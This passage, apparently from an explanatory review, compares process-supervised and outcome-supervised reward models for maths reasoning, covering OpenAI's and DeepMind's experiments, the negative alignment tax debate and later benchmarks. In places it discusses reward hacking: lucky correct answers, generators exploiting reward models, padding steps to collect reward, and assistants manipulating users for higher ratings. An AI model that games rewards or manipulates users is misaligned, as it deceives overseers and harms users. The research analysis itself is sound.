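On LessWrong, a discussion forum where the announcement was also posted, readers asked what an unaligned chain of thought would even look like in a maths problem. One commented that the experiments were about improving capabilities and related to safety only "by drawing an analogy". Another professed shock that human feedback requiring more effort had produced a better result.

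Lightman and colleagues describe reaching a correct answer through incorrect reasoning as "misaligned behavior". By that standard, the face-mask solution is misaligned, because it earns full reward in a way that the designers would reject. It is harmless here, but a good result that hides a bad process could be serious elsewhere.

The negative alignment tax is much less surprising if "aligned" just means "correct" here. A reward model that has learned to recognise correct steps is better at finding correct answers. People expect an alignment tax when safe behaviour and high scores conflict, for example when a model refuses a dangerous request that it could have fulfilled, but correct algebra seldom conflicts with correct answers.

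Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's lead to easier credit assignment, which also has nothing to do with safety. They say it helps most on hard problems, where most solutions are wrong and labeling one more whole solution "incorrect" adds little information. The sarcastic commenter made nearly the same point. If this explanation is right, accurate step labels should help whether or not they reflect human approval.

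A more direct test would be to label steps for safety and then measure both safety and performance. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) explores this kind of process supervision and explains why the labels are hard to get. Open models often answered safety-related questions without reasoning step by step, which left little to label. Automatic labelling methods such as Math-Shepherd's also need a definite answer to check against, but whether a reply is safe is often a matter of judgement.

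### Why mathematics is a special case

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had reached a more conditional view in 2022. They generally recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. For example, a chip layout can be judged by its area and power consumption, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. But someone who asks a factual question may be unable to rely even on a correct answer without seeing its sources.

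"Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" suggests that process feedback can compete in general only if people get better at understanding the work they judge, perhaps with help from AI. It also acknowledges that experiments had not yet confirmed the longer-term safety advantages it describes, and that GSM8K was too limited for studying some safety problems.

They argued that process and outcome feedback should agree more closely in mathematics than in most other domains. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also favours correct steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

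This supports the safety half of OpenAI's argument, since a benefit that is small in mathematics could be much larger where manipulation is rewarded. But it weakens the claim of a negative tax. If manipulation raises satisfaction ratings, a model trained on those ratings can score higher by manipulating users, and a model whose supervisors reject manipulative steps will tend to score lower. The tax would then be positive in the settings where process supervision has the most manipulation to prevent. A developer who judges models by the ratings will see a loss, even if satisfaction won by manipulation isn't real performance.

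### Whether the tax would stay negative

Some advocates of process supervision did not expect it to perform best. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede in the Ought essay that one could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system towards the final result, regardless of whether its parts keep their meaning. They note that it had already replaced more structured systems in image recognition and language processing. OpenAI cites the essay for the safety of process supervision, but the essay's argument implies, if anything, a positive alignment tax.

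Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, was also cautious. In a July 2023 interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said that step feedback had been much more effective because it gave the system more detailed information, but that it was "very unclear" whether it would compete in the long run with reinforcement learning on final answers. He added that an alignment tax matters a lot for a company selling a chatbot, but less for the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI then hoped to build, which would only have to be useful to OpenAI.

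The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023), addresses a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, not the maths experiments. In the proposal, an AI thinks in isolation and then suggests a step. A person sometimes judges the step before anyone carries it out, and the judgement affects only the thinking that led to it. Byrnes accepts that this would avoid rewarding an AI for seizing money or influence unnoticed. But he objects that every step is itself the outcome of a hidden process, which might include hours of brainstorming, so calling the method "process-based" is "almost a shell game".

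Byrnes allows that the tax "might be zero or negative right now", but he expects it to be very high for advanced AI. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might suggest asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The idea may be excellent, but a judge who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from many others that sound as sensible. To reward the useful suggestion, the judge might have to redo much of the project. Byrnes warns that his forecast assumes a future AI that learns by planning and reinforcement, and may not hold for language models.

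Byrnes and Kahn also bring up Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against a champion in 2016. Almost everyone watching took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo had estimated a chance of less than one in 10,000 that a human would play it. Kahn argues in Fortune that a human expert approving each move would have rejected it, and that process supervision would leave AI "well-aligned, but incapable of genius".

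The comparison is weaker for mathematics than for Go. The value of a strange move in Go may become clear only much later, whereas a reader can often check a strange step in a proof immediately. OpenAI's labelling rules also allowed sensible attempts that led nowhere, but not true steps that were slow to verify, so a brilliant leap would count as a bad step until the generator spelled it out. This might only make solutions longer, or it might discourage such leaps altogether.

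*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that developers will build more capable AI in any case, so the most valuable safety techniques are those that developers must adopt to stay competitive. It presents OpenAI's o1 model as the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each step improves both capability and safety, citing a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A reader replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the use of process supervision in o1's public documentation, which leaves the example unproven.

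Other replies concerned the baseline. If a developer knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, choosing the safer method still carries a positive tax. OpenAI's figure of −5.8 points compares a PRM only with an ORM, not with a third method that might beat both. Another reader noted that alignment work can improve AI systems on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI.

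### The questions in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what to call a tax, but much of it depends on facts that experiments, or the later conduct of developers, can settle:

- Does process supervision still perform better when the training data are comparable, when the scores train the generator, and when the rival is reinforcement learning on final answers?
- Does it reduce the share of correct answers that rest on wrong reasoning, or does an ORM do that nearly as well?
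- Do steps that people approve of show how the model reached its answer, or only what it wrote down?
- Does judging each step separately remove a model's incentive to influence its judges?
- Can a generator learn to exploit a PRM, as Lightman and colleagues feared a model might exploit outcome rewards?
- Did better results on MATH lead developers to train their models this way?

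## Did step supervision give better performance?

The best evidence that step supervision improves final answers dates from 2023. DeepMind had seen little difference between step and outcome supervision on grade-school problems in 2022, but OpenAI then measured a clear lead for its PRM on competition problems. Later results are less favourable. PRMs trained on OpenAI's step labels did worse than majority voting in a 2025 test, and worse than a model trained only on outcomes in a 2026 test. The best recent PRMs still beat majority voting by one to three percentage points.

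### DeepMind's results on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured its final-answer error on 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Their main comparison was between two models trained without a PRM. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which spell out every step. For outcome supervision, they put five worked examples in the model's prompt and then used expert iteration on final answers. With majority voting over 96 solutions, the process-supervised model got 22.3% of problems wrong, compared with 23.5% for the outcome-supervised model. When an ORM helped choose the answer, these error rates fell to 14.8% and 16.6%.

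A PRM and an ORM can only be compared if they start from the same generator. The table gives final-answer errors for generators that were all first trained to imitate human solutions.

| Further training of the generator | Single solution | Majority voting | Voting weighted by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% (ORM), 14.1% (PRM) |
| Expert iteration on final answers | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% (ORM) |
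| Expert iteration with an ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% (ORM) |
| Expert iteration with a PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% (PRM) |

The PRM's advantage of 0.7 points was about nine problems when the reward models only chose among solutions, and the ORM was ahead by about three problems when they also trained the generator. The only sizeable gap was for single solutions, where training with the ORM gave 3.2 points less error than training with the PRM. The labels may not be the cause, because expert iteration picked one step at a time with the PRM but whole solutions with the ORM. In early tests, choosing step by step had raised error by one or two points when a reward model picked the answer.

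Uesato and colleagues also let the model decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. With the PRM, skipping 30% of the problems cut the error rate on the rest to 2.7%, from 14.1% when the model answered everything. The ORM also cut error about fivefold. On prealgebra problems from MATH, which none of the models had trained on, every version got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear trend by type of supervision.

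### OpenAI's results on MATH

Lightman and colleagues had their GPT-4 generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM was ahead however many solutions it chose from, and its lead grew as that number increased. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores had helped slightly at DeepMind but made no noticeable difference here.

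With 500 problems, chance could account for some of the gap. Treating the PRM's and the ORM's scores as independent gives the 5.8-point difference a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the lead is a little over two standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since both models chose from the same solutions to the same problems.

Lightman and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM led in every group. On the easiest problems, the ORM became slightly less accurate as the number of candidates grew, because the larger pool included wrong solutions that it scored highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same candidates. A large pool helped most on the hardest problems. To show the PRM at its best, the researchers picked the problem of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in about 0.1%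 of attempts, or roughly two of the 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%, which matches the ratio of 78.2 to 72.4. It estimates that this gain was equivalent to using roughly eight times as much training compute. Fine-tuning the reward model took about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining, but that figure excludes the human work of labelling the steps.

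MATH problems circulate online, so some might have been in GPT-4's training data. Lightman and colleagues expected this to help all three methods about equally. As a check, they also tested the methods on questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students can take for university credit, and from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). These exams came out after OpenAI had assembled the pretraining data. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

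| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234, and using 234 as the total also reproduces the PRM's overall score.

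The PRM did best on all four exams. Its 9.1-point lead over the ORM is larger than on MATH, partly because the ORM did badly. The ORM was less accurate than majority voting on the three AP exams, and scored higher overall only because of the AMC questions. The chemistry and physics results suggest that the PRM's ability carries over to nearby subjects, at least for questions with definite answers.

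### Other differences between the PRM and the ORM

OpenAI's two large reward models differed in their training data as well as their type of supervision. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and none of them were in PRM800K. The PRM learned mostly from convincing solutions with wrong answers, since only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer. Lightman and colleagues thought such a lopsided set would make poor training data for an ORM. They tried adding random solutions to the set, but the ORM didn't improve.

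The ORM's labels also rewarded lucky answers like the one in the face-mask problem. How much this mattered depends on how common such solutions were, and later measurements of that disagree. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning are extremely rare on the same 500 MATH problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found flawed reasoning in a substantial share, with the share rising on harder problems.

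The larger training set should have helped the ORM, while the careful selection of solutions helped the PRM. The 5.8-point gap is therefore the difference between the best reward models that OpenAI could build with each method, and does not measure the effect of step labels alone.

### A large PRM as the labeller

To isolate that effect, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment. Having people relabel many datasets would have cost too much, so the large PRM took their place. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained small reward models on them, starting from language models pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. They labelled each set of solutions in three ways:

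- **Step labels from the large PRM**, up to the first step it judged wrong.
- **Solution labels from the large PRM**, which counted a solution as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- **Solution labels from the answer key**, as in ordinary outcome supervision.

The large PRM tended to rate steps too favorably, so the researchers counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.

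They then tested each small reward model by having it choose among 500 solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. When the models were trained on 200 solutions per problem, solution labels from the large PRM gave noticeably better results than labels from the answer key.

Because the training solutions were identical, differences in their quantity and selection can't explain the results. The experiment also separates two possible advantages of step supervision. Replacing the answer key with the large PRM's solution labels mainly stops rewarding solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Using step labels instead of solution labels also shows the reward model where the first error is. Both changes helped, and the gain from the second is the paper's cleanest evidence that step labels themselves improve a reward model.

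The experiment uses the large PRM's judgements as correct labels, but that PRM makes mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The probability that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved. The generator counted only one of those two and answered 1/6. The PRM missed the error, so it would have labelled the solution correct. But such errors are unlikely to have created the small PRM's lead, because the experiment used the answer key to compare the reward models.

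A more serious limitation is that the labels come from a much stronger model, which was itself trained on PRM800K. Step labels pass more of that model's knowledge to the small model than a single verdict on the whole solution does. The experiment therefore shows that detailed labels from a good judge are useful, but not how well human step labels would compare for the same money, since checking answers against a key costs almost nothing.

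Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's solution labels the more relevant outcome baseline, because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. But the large PRM produces those labels by scoring every step, so this baseline already includes a good deal of process supervision. Developers who use outcome supervision because it is cheap will usually have only the answer key. Step labels had a larger lead over the answer-key baseline, partly because they removed solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

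### Credit assignment and data efficiency

A simple calculation shows why easier credit assignment, OpenAI's explanation for the PRM's lead, should matter most on hard problems. Suppose that a generator solves a problem with probability $p$, that its solutions have $T$ steps, and that the first error in a wrong solution is equally likely to be in any of them. Measured in bits, the average information in a label is

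$$\text{outcome} = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad \text{location of first error} = (1-p)\log_2 T$$

For a ten-step solution, the outcome supplies about 0.29 bits whether the generator solves the problem 5% or 95% of the time. The location of the error adds about 3.2 bits at a 5% solve rate but only 0.17 at 95%, because few solutions then contain an error.

If this explanation is right, the PRM's lead should be small on easy problems, yet OpenAI saw a lead there too. Other differences may have contributed, such as the PRM's better-chosen training examples or the solutions in the ORM's training set that reached the right answer by luck.

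OpenAI's 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency came from choosing which solutions to label, not from replacing outcome labels with step labels. In the small-scale experiment, the researchers trained a selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they kept for each problem, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained. They compared how accuracy changed with dataset size for selected and randomly chosen solutions, and concluded that the selected solutions were as useful as about 2.6 times as many random ones.

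The largest selected dataset fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because it included a fifth of the available solutions and so had less variety. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selector as the labels came in, as they had done when they built PRM800K. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. The 2.6-fold figure therefore supports selecting convincing wrong answers, but not repeatedly retraining the selector.

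### Why DeepMind and OpenAI got different results

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two papers to the amount of step supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a reward model trained on a few step-labelled solutions did about as well as one trained on many outcome-labelled solutions, and outperformed it as the number of step-labelled solutions grew. DeepMind annotated 1,560 solutions for its PRM, while its ORM used 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems, or about 680,000. OpenAI trained its PRM on 75,000 solutions, nearly 50 times as many as DeepMind's PRM used.

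This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in other ways. DeepMind's PRM started from the weights of its ORM, so one would expect the two to behave alike. GSM8K problems are also easier than MATH problems and have shorter solutions, which leaves less to gain from locating an error. Math-Shepherd's results suggest the benchmark matters. Its PRM, trained on automatic labels made the same way for both benchmarks, led the ORM by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH. Repeating DeepMind's GSM8K experiment with many more step labels would test OpenAI's explanation directly.

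The two groups also appear to measure the amount of data differently. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision reaches a similar error rate with less labelling. They count the text that people have to supply for each question, which is much shorter for a final answer than for a worked solution. Lightman and colleagues, describing the same study, say process supervision achieved similar results with less data. They appear to be counting labelled solutions, of which the PRM needed far fewer. Both claims are correct by these measures, but the PRM also benefited from the ORM's data through the weights it inherited.

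### Best-of-N tests since 2025

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, tested a PRM trained on PRM800K on solutions from a newer generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The generator wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of several ways of choosing among them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
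|---|---|
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 64.9% |
| Majority voting | 66.2% |
| Improved 7B Qwen PRM | 67.6% |
| 72B Qwen ORM | 68.9% |
| 72B Qwen PRM | 69.3% |
| A perfect chooser | 74.7% |

The PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels did worse than voting. Most of its shortfall came from Minerva Math and MMLU STEM, two benchmarks that cover more than pure mathematics. On MATH it scored 86.9%, compared with 87.1% for voting.

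This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the conditions were different. Lightman and colleagues chose among up to 1,860 solutions and found that the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased, while Zhang and colleagues chose among eight. The PRM800K labels are also for solutions by a version of GPT-4, whose style and typical mistakes may differ from Qwen's. And the new generator was much stronger, so its most common answer was usually right and a reward model had less room to improve on it.

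The improved PRM beat voting on all seven benchmarks, but its labels came from automatic methods. At 72 billion parameters, the difference between the PRM and the ORM seemed small. The PRM was 0.4 points ahead on average, but the ORM did better on four of the seven benchmarks. Gadetsky and colleagues also improved accuracy by using a PRM trained without human step labels to choose among up to 256 solutions, though the gains depended on the generator and its size.

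Best-of-N can also penalise a PRM for judging steps well. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, and another reasons soundly until an error in the last line. A PRM that ranks the second solution higher has judged more of the reasoning correctly, but its choice counts as an error in best-of-N. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the PRM trained on PRM800K located errors better than two PRMs trained on machine-generated labels, but did worse than both in best-of-8. This is a good reason to measure step judgement separately, although the negative alignment tax was a claim about final answers.

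### Comparisons with matched models and budgets

When two reward models choose from the same set of solutions, generating those solutions takes the same compute, but the models may differ in size, training data or scoring time. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, controlled for more of these differences by training ORMs and PRMs from the same language models. In mathematics, the PRM beat the ORM when both were trained on PRM800K and chose from 16 solutions per problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ORM did worse than majority voting. Both types took about 0.0005 seconds to score a solution, so the PRM's advantage did not come from extra compute during scoring.

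The researchers then trained both types on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, and the advantage disappeared. The step labels for this data came from another language model and were probably less reliable than human ones. Lee and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the labels in PRM800K and found that the ordinary PRM was very sensitive to the errors.

They also tested reward models that write out an assessment of a solution before giving a verdict. An ORM of this kind was the most reliable across the 14 subjects, and slightly better than the corresponding PRM in mathematics. It needed only outcome labels for training, but it can still examine the steps as it writes its assessment. It took about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as the ordinary ORM or PRM, so comparing it with them is unfair when computing is limited.

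The PRMs did worse on long solutions. If one multiplies the step scores, their logarithms add up, and so do the errors in those logarithms. In the simplest case, where each step has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log r_t\right)=T\sigma^2$$

A 20-step solution then has four times the error variance of a five-step one. An ORM avoids this accumulation because it scores the whole solution once. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the PRM's expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the ORM's stays below a fixed bound.

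Long solutions also give a model more chances to correct itself. PRMs usually learn that everything after the first error is wrong, so they can miss a later correction. In ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, 15.3% of the cases contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and the PRMs were particularly bad at predicting the outcome of these. However, some of these solutions reach the right answer by luck rather than by correcting the error, and a PRM should give those a low score.

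Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built the possibility of recovery into the score. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks a valid solution, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. The probability $p_t$ that the solution is valid after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t, \qquad p_0=1$$

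If repair is impossible, every $\beta_t$ is zero and $p_t$ is the product of the terms $1-\alpha_t$, which is the product rule OpenAI used. Because each $p_t$ depends on the previous one, the researchers can train the model on step labels and final outcomes together.

They compared this method with several others on best-of-N selection for the 500 MATH problems, averaging over six generators and five values of N from 8 to 128. They also used each reward model to train a generator by reinforcement learning, and averaged the generator's accuracy over six benchmarks.

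| Reward model | Best-of-N | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (single solution or untrained generator) | 64.4% | 59.2% |
| Final-answer checking only | not applicable | 63.0% |
| PRM trained on 20% of PRM800K | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Model trained on outcome labels | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen PRM (7B) | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM, with both kinds of label | 74.4% | 65.4% |

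All the reinforcement learning runs started from the same generator and used the same training problems and optimisation budget. The basic algorithm, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem and rewards each one according to how it compares with the group's average. If every solution is wrong, they all get the same reward and the generator learns nothing from the problem. Gan and colleagues used the reward models only in those cases.

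Even in that limited role, the PRM trained on human step labels alone made the generator slightly worse, while checking final answers improved it by 3.8 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to step labels, because the model trained on outcomes had more training examples, and an AI judge had filtered out many cases in which the answer and the reasoning disagreed.

The combined method better shows what step labels can add. With outcome labels alone, it scored 74.2% in best-of-N and 61.6% after reinforcement learning. Adding step labels raised the best-of-N score by only 0.2 points but the reinforcement learning score by 3.8. In this experiment, step labels helped more in training the generator, which OpenAI did not try in 2023, than in choosing among its solutions.

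### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

A learner who sees only outcomes can sometimes work out which steps were responsible by comparing many solutions. Suppose that step A followed by B earns 1 point, and A followed by C earns 0. The difference must come from B and C. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a general method. Given solutions $\tau$ with total rewards $R$, they look for a step reward $r$ whose sum matches the totals as closely as possible:

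$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\right)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$, and $a_h$ is the step taken. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use $\hat r$ as if it came from step labels. With $n$ solutions, the error in the estimated value of a policy (a way of choosing steps) is, up to a constant, at most

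$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is large if the policy often takes steps that are rare in the data.

The result is surprising because $C$ concerns individual steps, while a learner with only total rewards might be expected to need data covering whole sequences of steps, whose number can grow exponentially with their length. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. The polynomial factors can still be large in practice. By this bound, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many solutions.

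The theorem also fits language models less well than it appears to. The comparison of B with C works because step A occurs in both solutions. For a language model, the situation before each step is all the text so far, which two long solutions rarely share. Discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps then amounts to covering whole sequences, which removes the main saving. The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. Final-answer marking satisfies this if the last step receives all the reward, but the learner then gets no information about whether the earlier steps were correct.

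Jia and colleagues also prove that training on automatic step scores like Math-Shepherd's, which estimate the chance of success after each step, can lead to a worse policy. They recommend using the *advantage* instead, which is the success rate after a step minus the rate before it. If the chance of success is 80% both before and after a step, the advantage is zero. A reward equal to the success rate would be 0.8, and a generator could collect it repeatedly by adding steps that achieve nothing. Math-Shepherd's generators did improve with rewards of this kind, but the theory does not guarantee this.

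## Did it give correct reasoning behind correct answers?

In DeepMind's 2022 experiments on grade-school maths, process supervision reduced the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning (trace error) from 19.8%, for a model trained only on final answers, to 3.5%, for a model that had learned from human solutions and used a PRM to choose among its own answers. But an ORM, which was trained without step labels, did almost as well as the PRM. On harder problems, PRMs from 2024 and 2025 often missed the errors behind correct answers, and those trained on Monte Carlo labels missed nearly all of them.

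### How DeepMind measured trace error

Uesato and colleagues compared ten models. For each model, two raters looked for the first major mistake in its solutions to 200 GSM8K problems that it had answered correctly. The trace error is the average of the two raters' results. In the ranges below, the lower figure counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found a mistake, and the upper figure counts it if either did.

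| Training of the generator | Method of choosing a solution | Trace error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority voting | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with an ORM | ORM | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority voting | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
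| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Imitation, then final answers | Majority voting | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Imitation, then final answers | ORM | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an ORM | ORM | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

These figures come from the results table. The paper's conclusion gives 12.7% instead of 12.4% for final-answer training with an ORM, and 3.4% instead of 3.5% for imitation with a PRM.

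Disagreement between raters can't explain the drop from 19.8% to 3.5%, since the two ranges don't overlap. But it could explain the difference between the ORM's 4.4% and the PRM's 3.5%, which is about two solutions out of 200. For the model with the lowest trace error, 3.4%, the two raters never agreed that a solution was faulty.

The paper prints five randomly chosen errors by the model trained only on final answers, and they vary a good deal in seriousness. In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model added the sales up to 55 instead of 65, subtracted 55 from 120 to get 65, and treated the remainder as the number sold. The two mistakes cancelled out, so it correctly concluded that Sam was 55 crates short. In another case, the rater objected only to a blank line before the answer, and the researchers say they would have counted the solution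 as correct.

### Human solutions, outcome labels and step labels

About half of the improvement came from imitating GSM8K's human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision but doesn't involve a PRM. Under majority voting, trace error was 11.4% after imitation, 8.4 points lower than the 19.8% after training on final answers. Choosing solutions with an ORM instead of by voting removed another 7.0 points. Replacing the ORM with a PRM removed a further 0.9 points. The PRM was trained on step labels that people gave to the model's own solutions, the kind of feedback OpenAI later argued for.

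A reward model can lower trace error without changing any answers, by scoring sound solutions above faulty ones that reach the same answer. Majority voting returns a random solution from those that reached the most common answer, whereas a reward model selects the highest-scoring solution, often from dozens.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to get low trace error without human-written solutions, apart from the five worked examples in the prompt. When they trained the generator against an ORM instead of directly on final answers, average trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They conclude that this closes much of the gap. But the lower end of the range, which counts only mistakes that both raters found, rose slightly from 2.1% to 2.6%.

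Training on final answers did little harm to the reasoning of a model that had already learned from human solutions. Its trace error under majority voting rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not statistically significant, and it got more answers right.

Sound reasoning may also help a reward model judge when to withhold an answer. Skipping the 30% of problems with the lowest scores cut final-answer error about fivefold for the model trained by imitation, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers. The researchers suggest that a reward model can rely more on the steps when they are usually correct, but say this needs more study.

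### Why an ORM favoured sound reasoning

The ORM's success is surprising because its training labels count lucky answers as correct, such as the one in the face-mask problem. Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with both kinds of label on 162 solutions with 913 steps. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, which the ORM was trained to predict, only 77% of the time.

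Part of this gap would arise even if the ORM only predicted whether a solution would succeed. An outcome label marks every step of a failed solution as incorrect, including the sound steps before the mistake. An ORM given only those sound steps can't detect a mistake that comes later. If it predicts success, its prediction matches the step label but not the outcome label.

The researchers' check on the last step avoids this problem, because nothing remains to be forecast. There the two labels differ only if a solution has a correct answer and faulty reasoning. Suppose that such solutions make up a share $d$ of the total, and that the ORM rejects a share $r$ of them. Then

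$$\text{agreement with step labels} - \text{agreement with outcome labels} = dr - d(1-r) = d(2r-1)$$

The ORM again agreed more with the step labels, so $r$ must be above one half, meaning that the ORM rejected most of the lucky solutions even though its training data would have labelled them correct. Probably only a few of the 162 were lucky, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. The trace errors fit this explanation, because raters examined only solutions with correct answers, and an ORM that checked only the answer would not have favoured those with sound reasoning.

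The researchers warn that the result may not hold outside maths. Whether it does depends on how much the written steps help in judging the answer, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers. Where wrong steps often lead to right answers, an outcome reward model (ORM) is less likely to learn that they predict failure.

On some tasks outside maths, models do give flawed reasoning for correct answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also tested models that judge which of two replies to a user is better, and they often picked the right reply but gave a flawed critique. A model can easily be right for a bad reason when it has only two options, but this is harder on a maths problem, which has many possible answers.

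### ProcessBench and harder maths

OpenAI's 2023 experiments can't show whether step labels matter more on harder problems, because Lightman and colleagues graded the solutions their reward models chose only by final answer and did not report trace error. They cite the DeepMind paper for the claim that process supervision reduces correct answers with incorrect reasoning, but an ORM achieved nearly the same reduction in that paper.

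*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, tests this ability on harder maths. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model under test must find the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. In one example, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then makes its first error by using the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign.

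The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam. Even so, they hesitated over the competition problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution at first, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. The first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Evidently, people find it much harder to label steps correctly on difficult problems.

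The researchers had chosen equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers. Among those with correct answers, the annotators found faulty reasoning in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The figure for GSM8K, the benchmark where DeepMind measured the benefit, is as low as DeepMind's best results even though no reward model chose the solutions, but the annotators and instructions were different. By 2024, then, correct answers on GSM8K rarely had faulty reasoning behind them. But the assumption that bad reasoning rarely gives right answers fails on olympiad problems, at least for the models of that time.

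ProcessBench scores combine the accuracy $a$ on faulty solutions with the accuracy $b$ on sound ones, using the harmonic mean:

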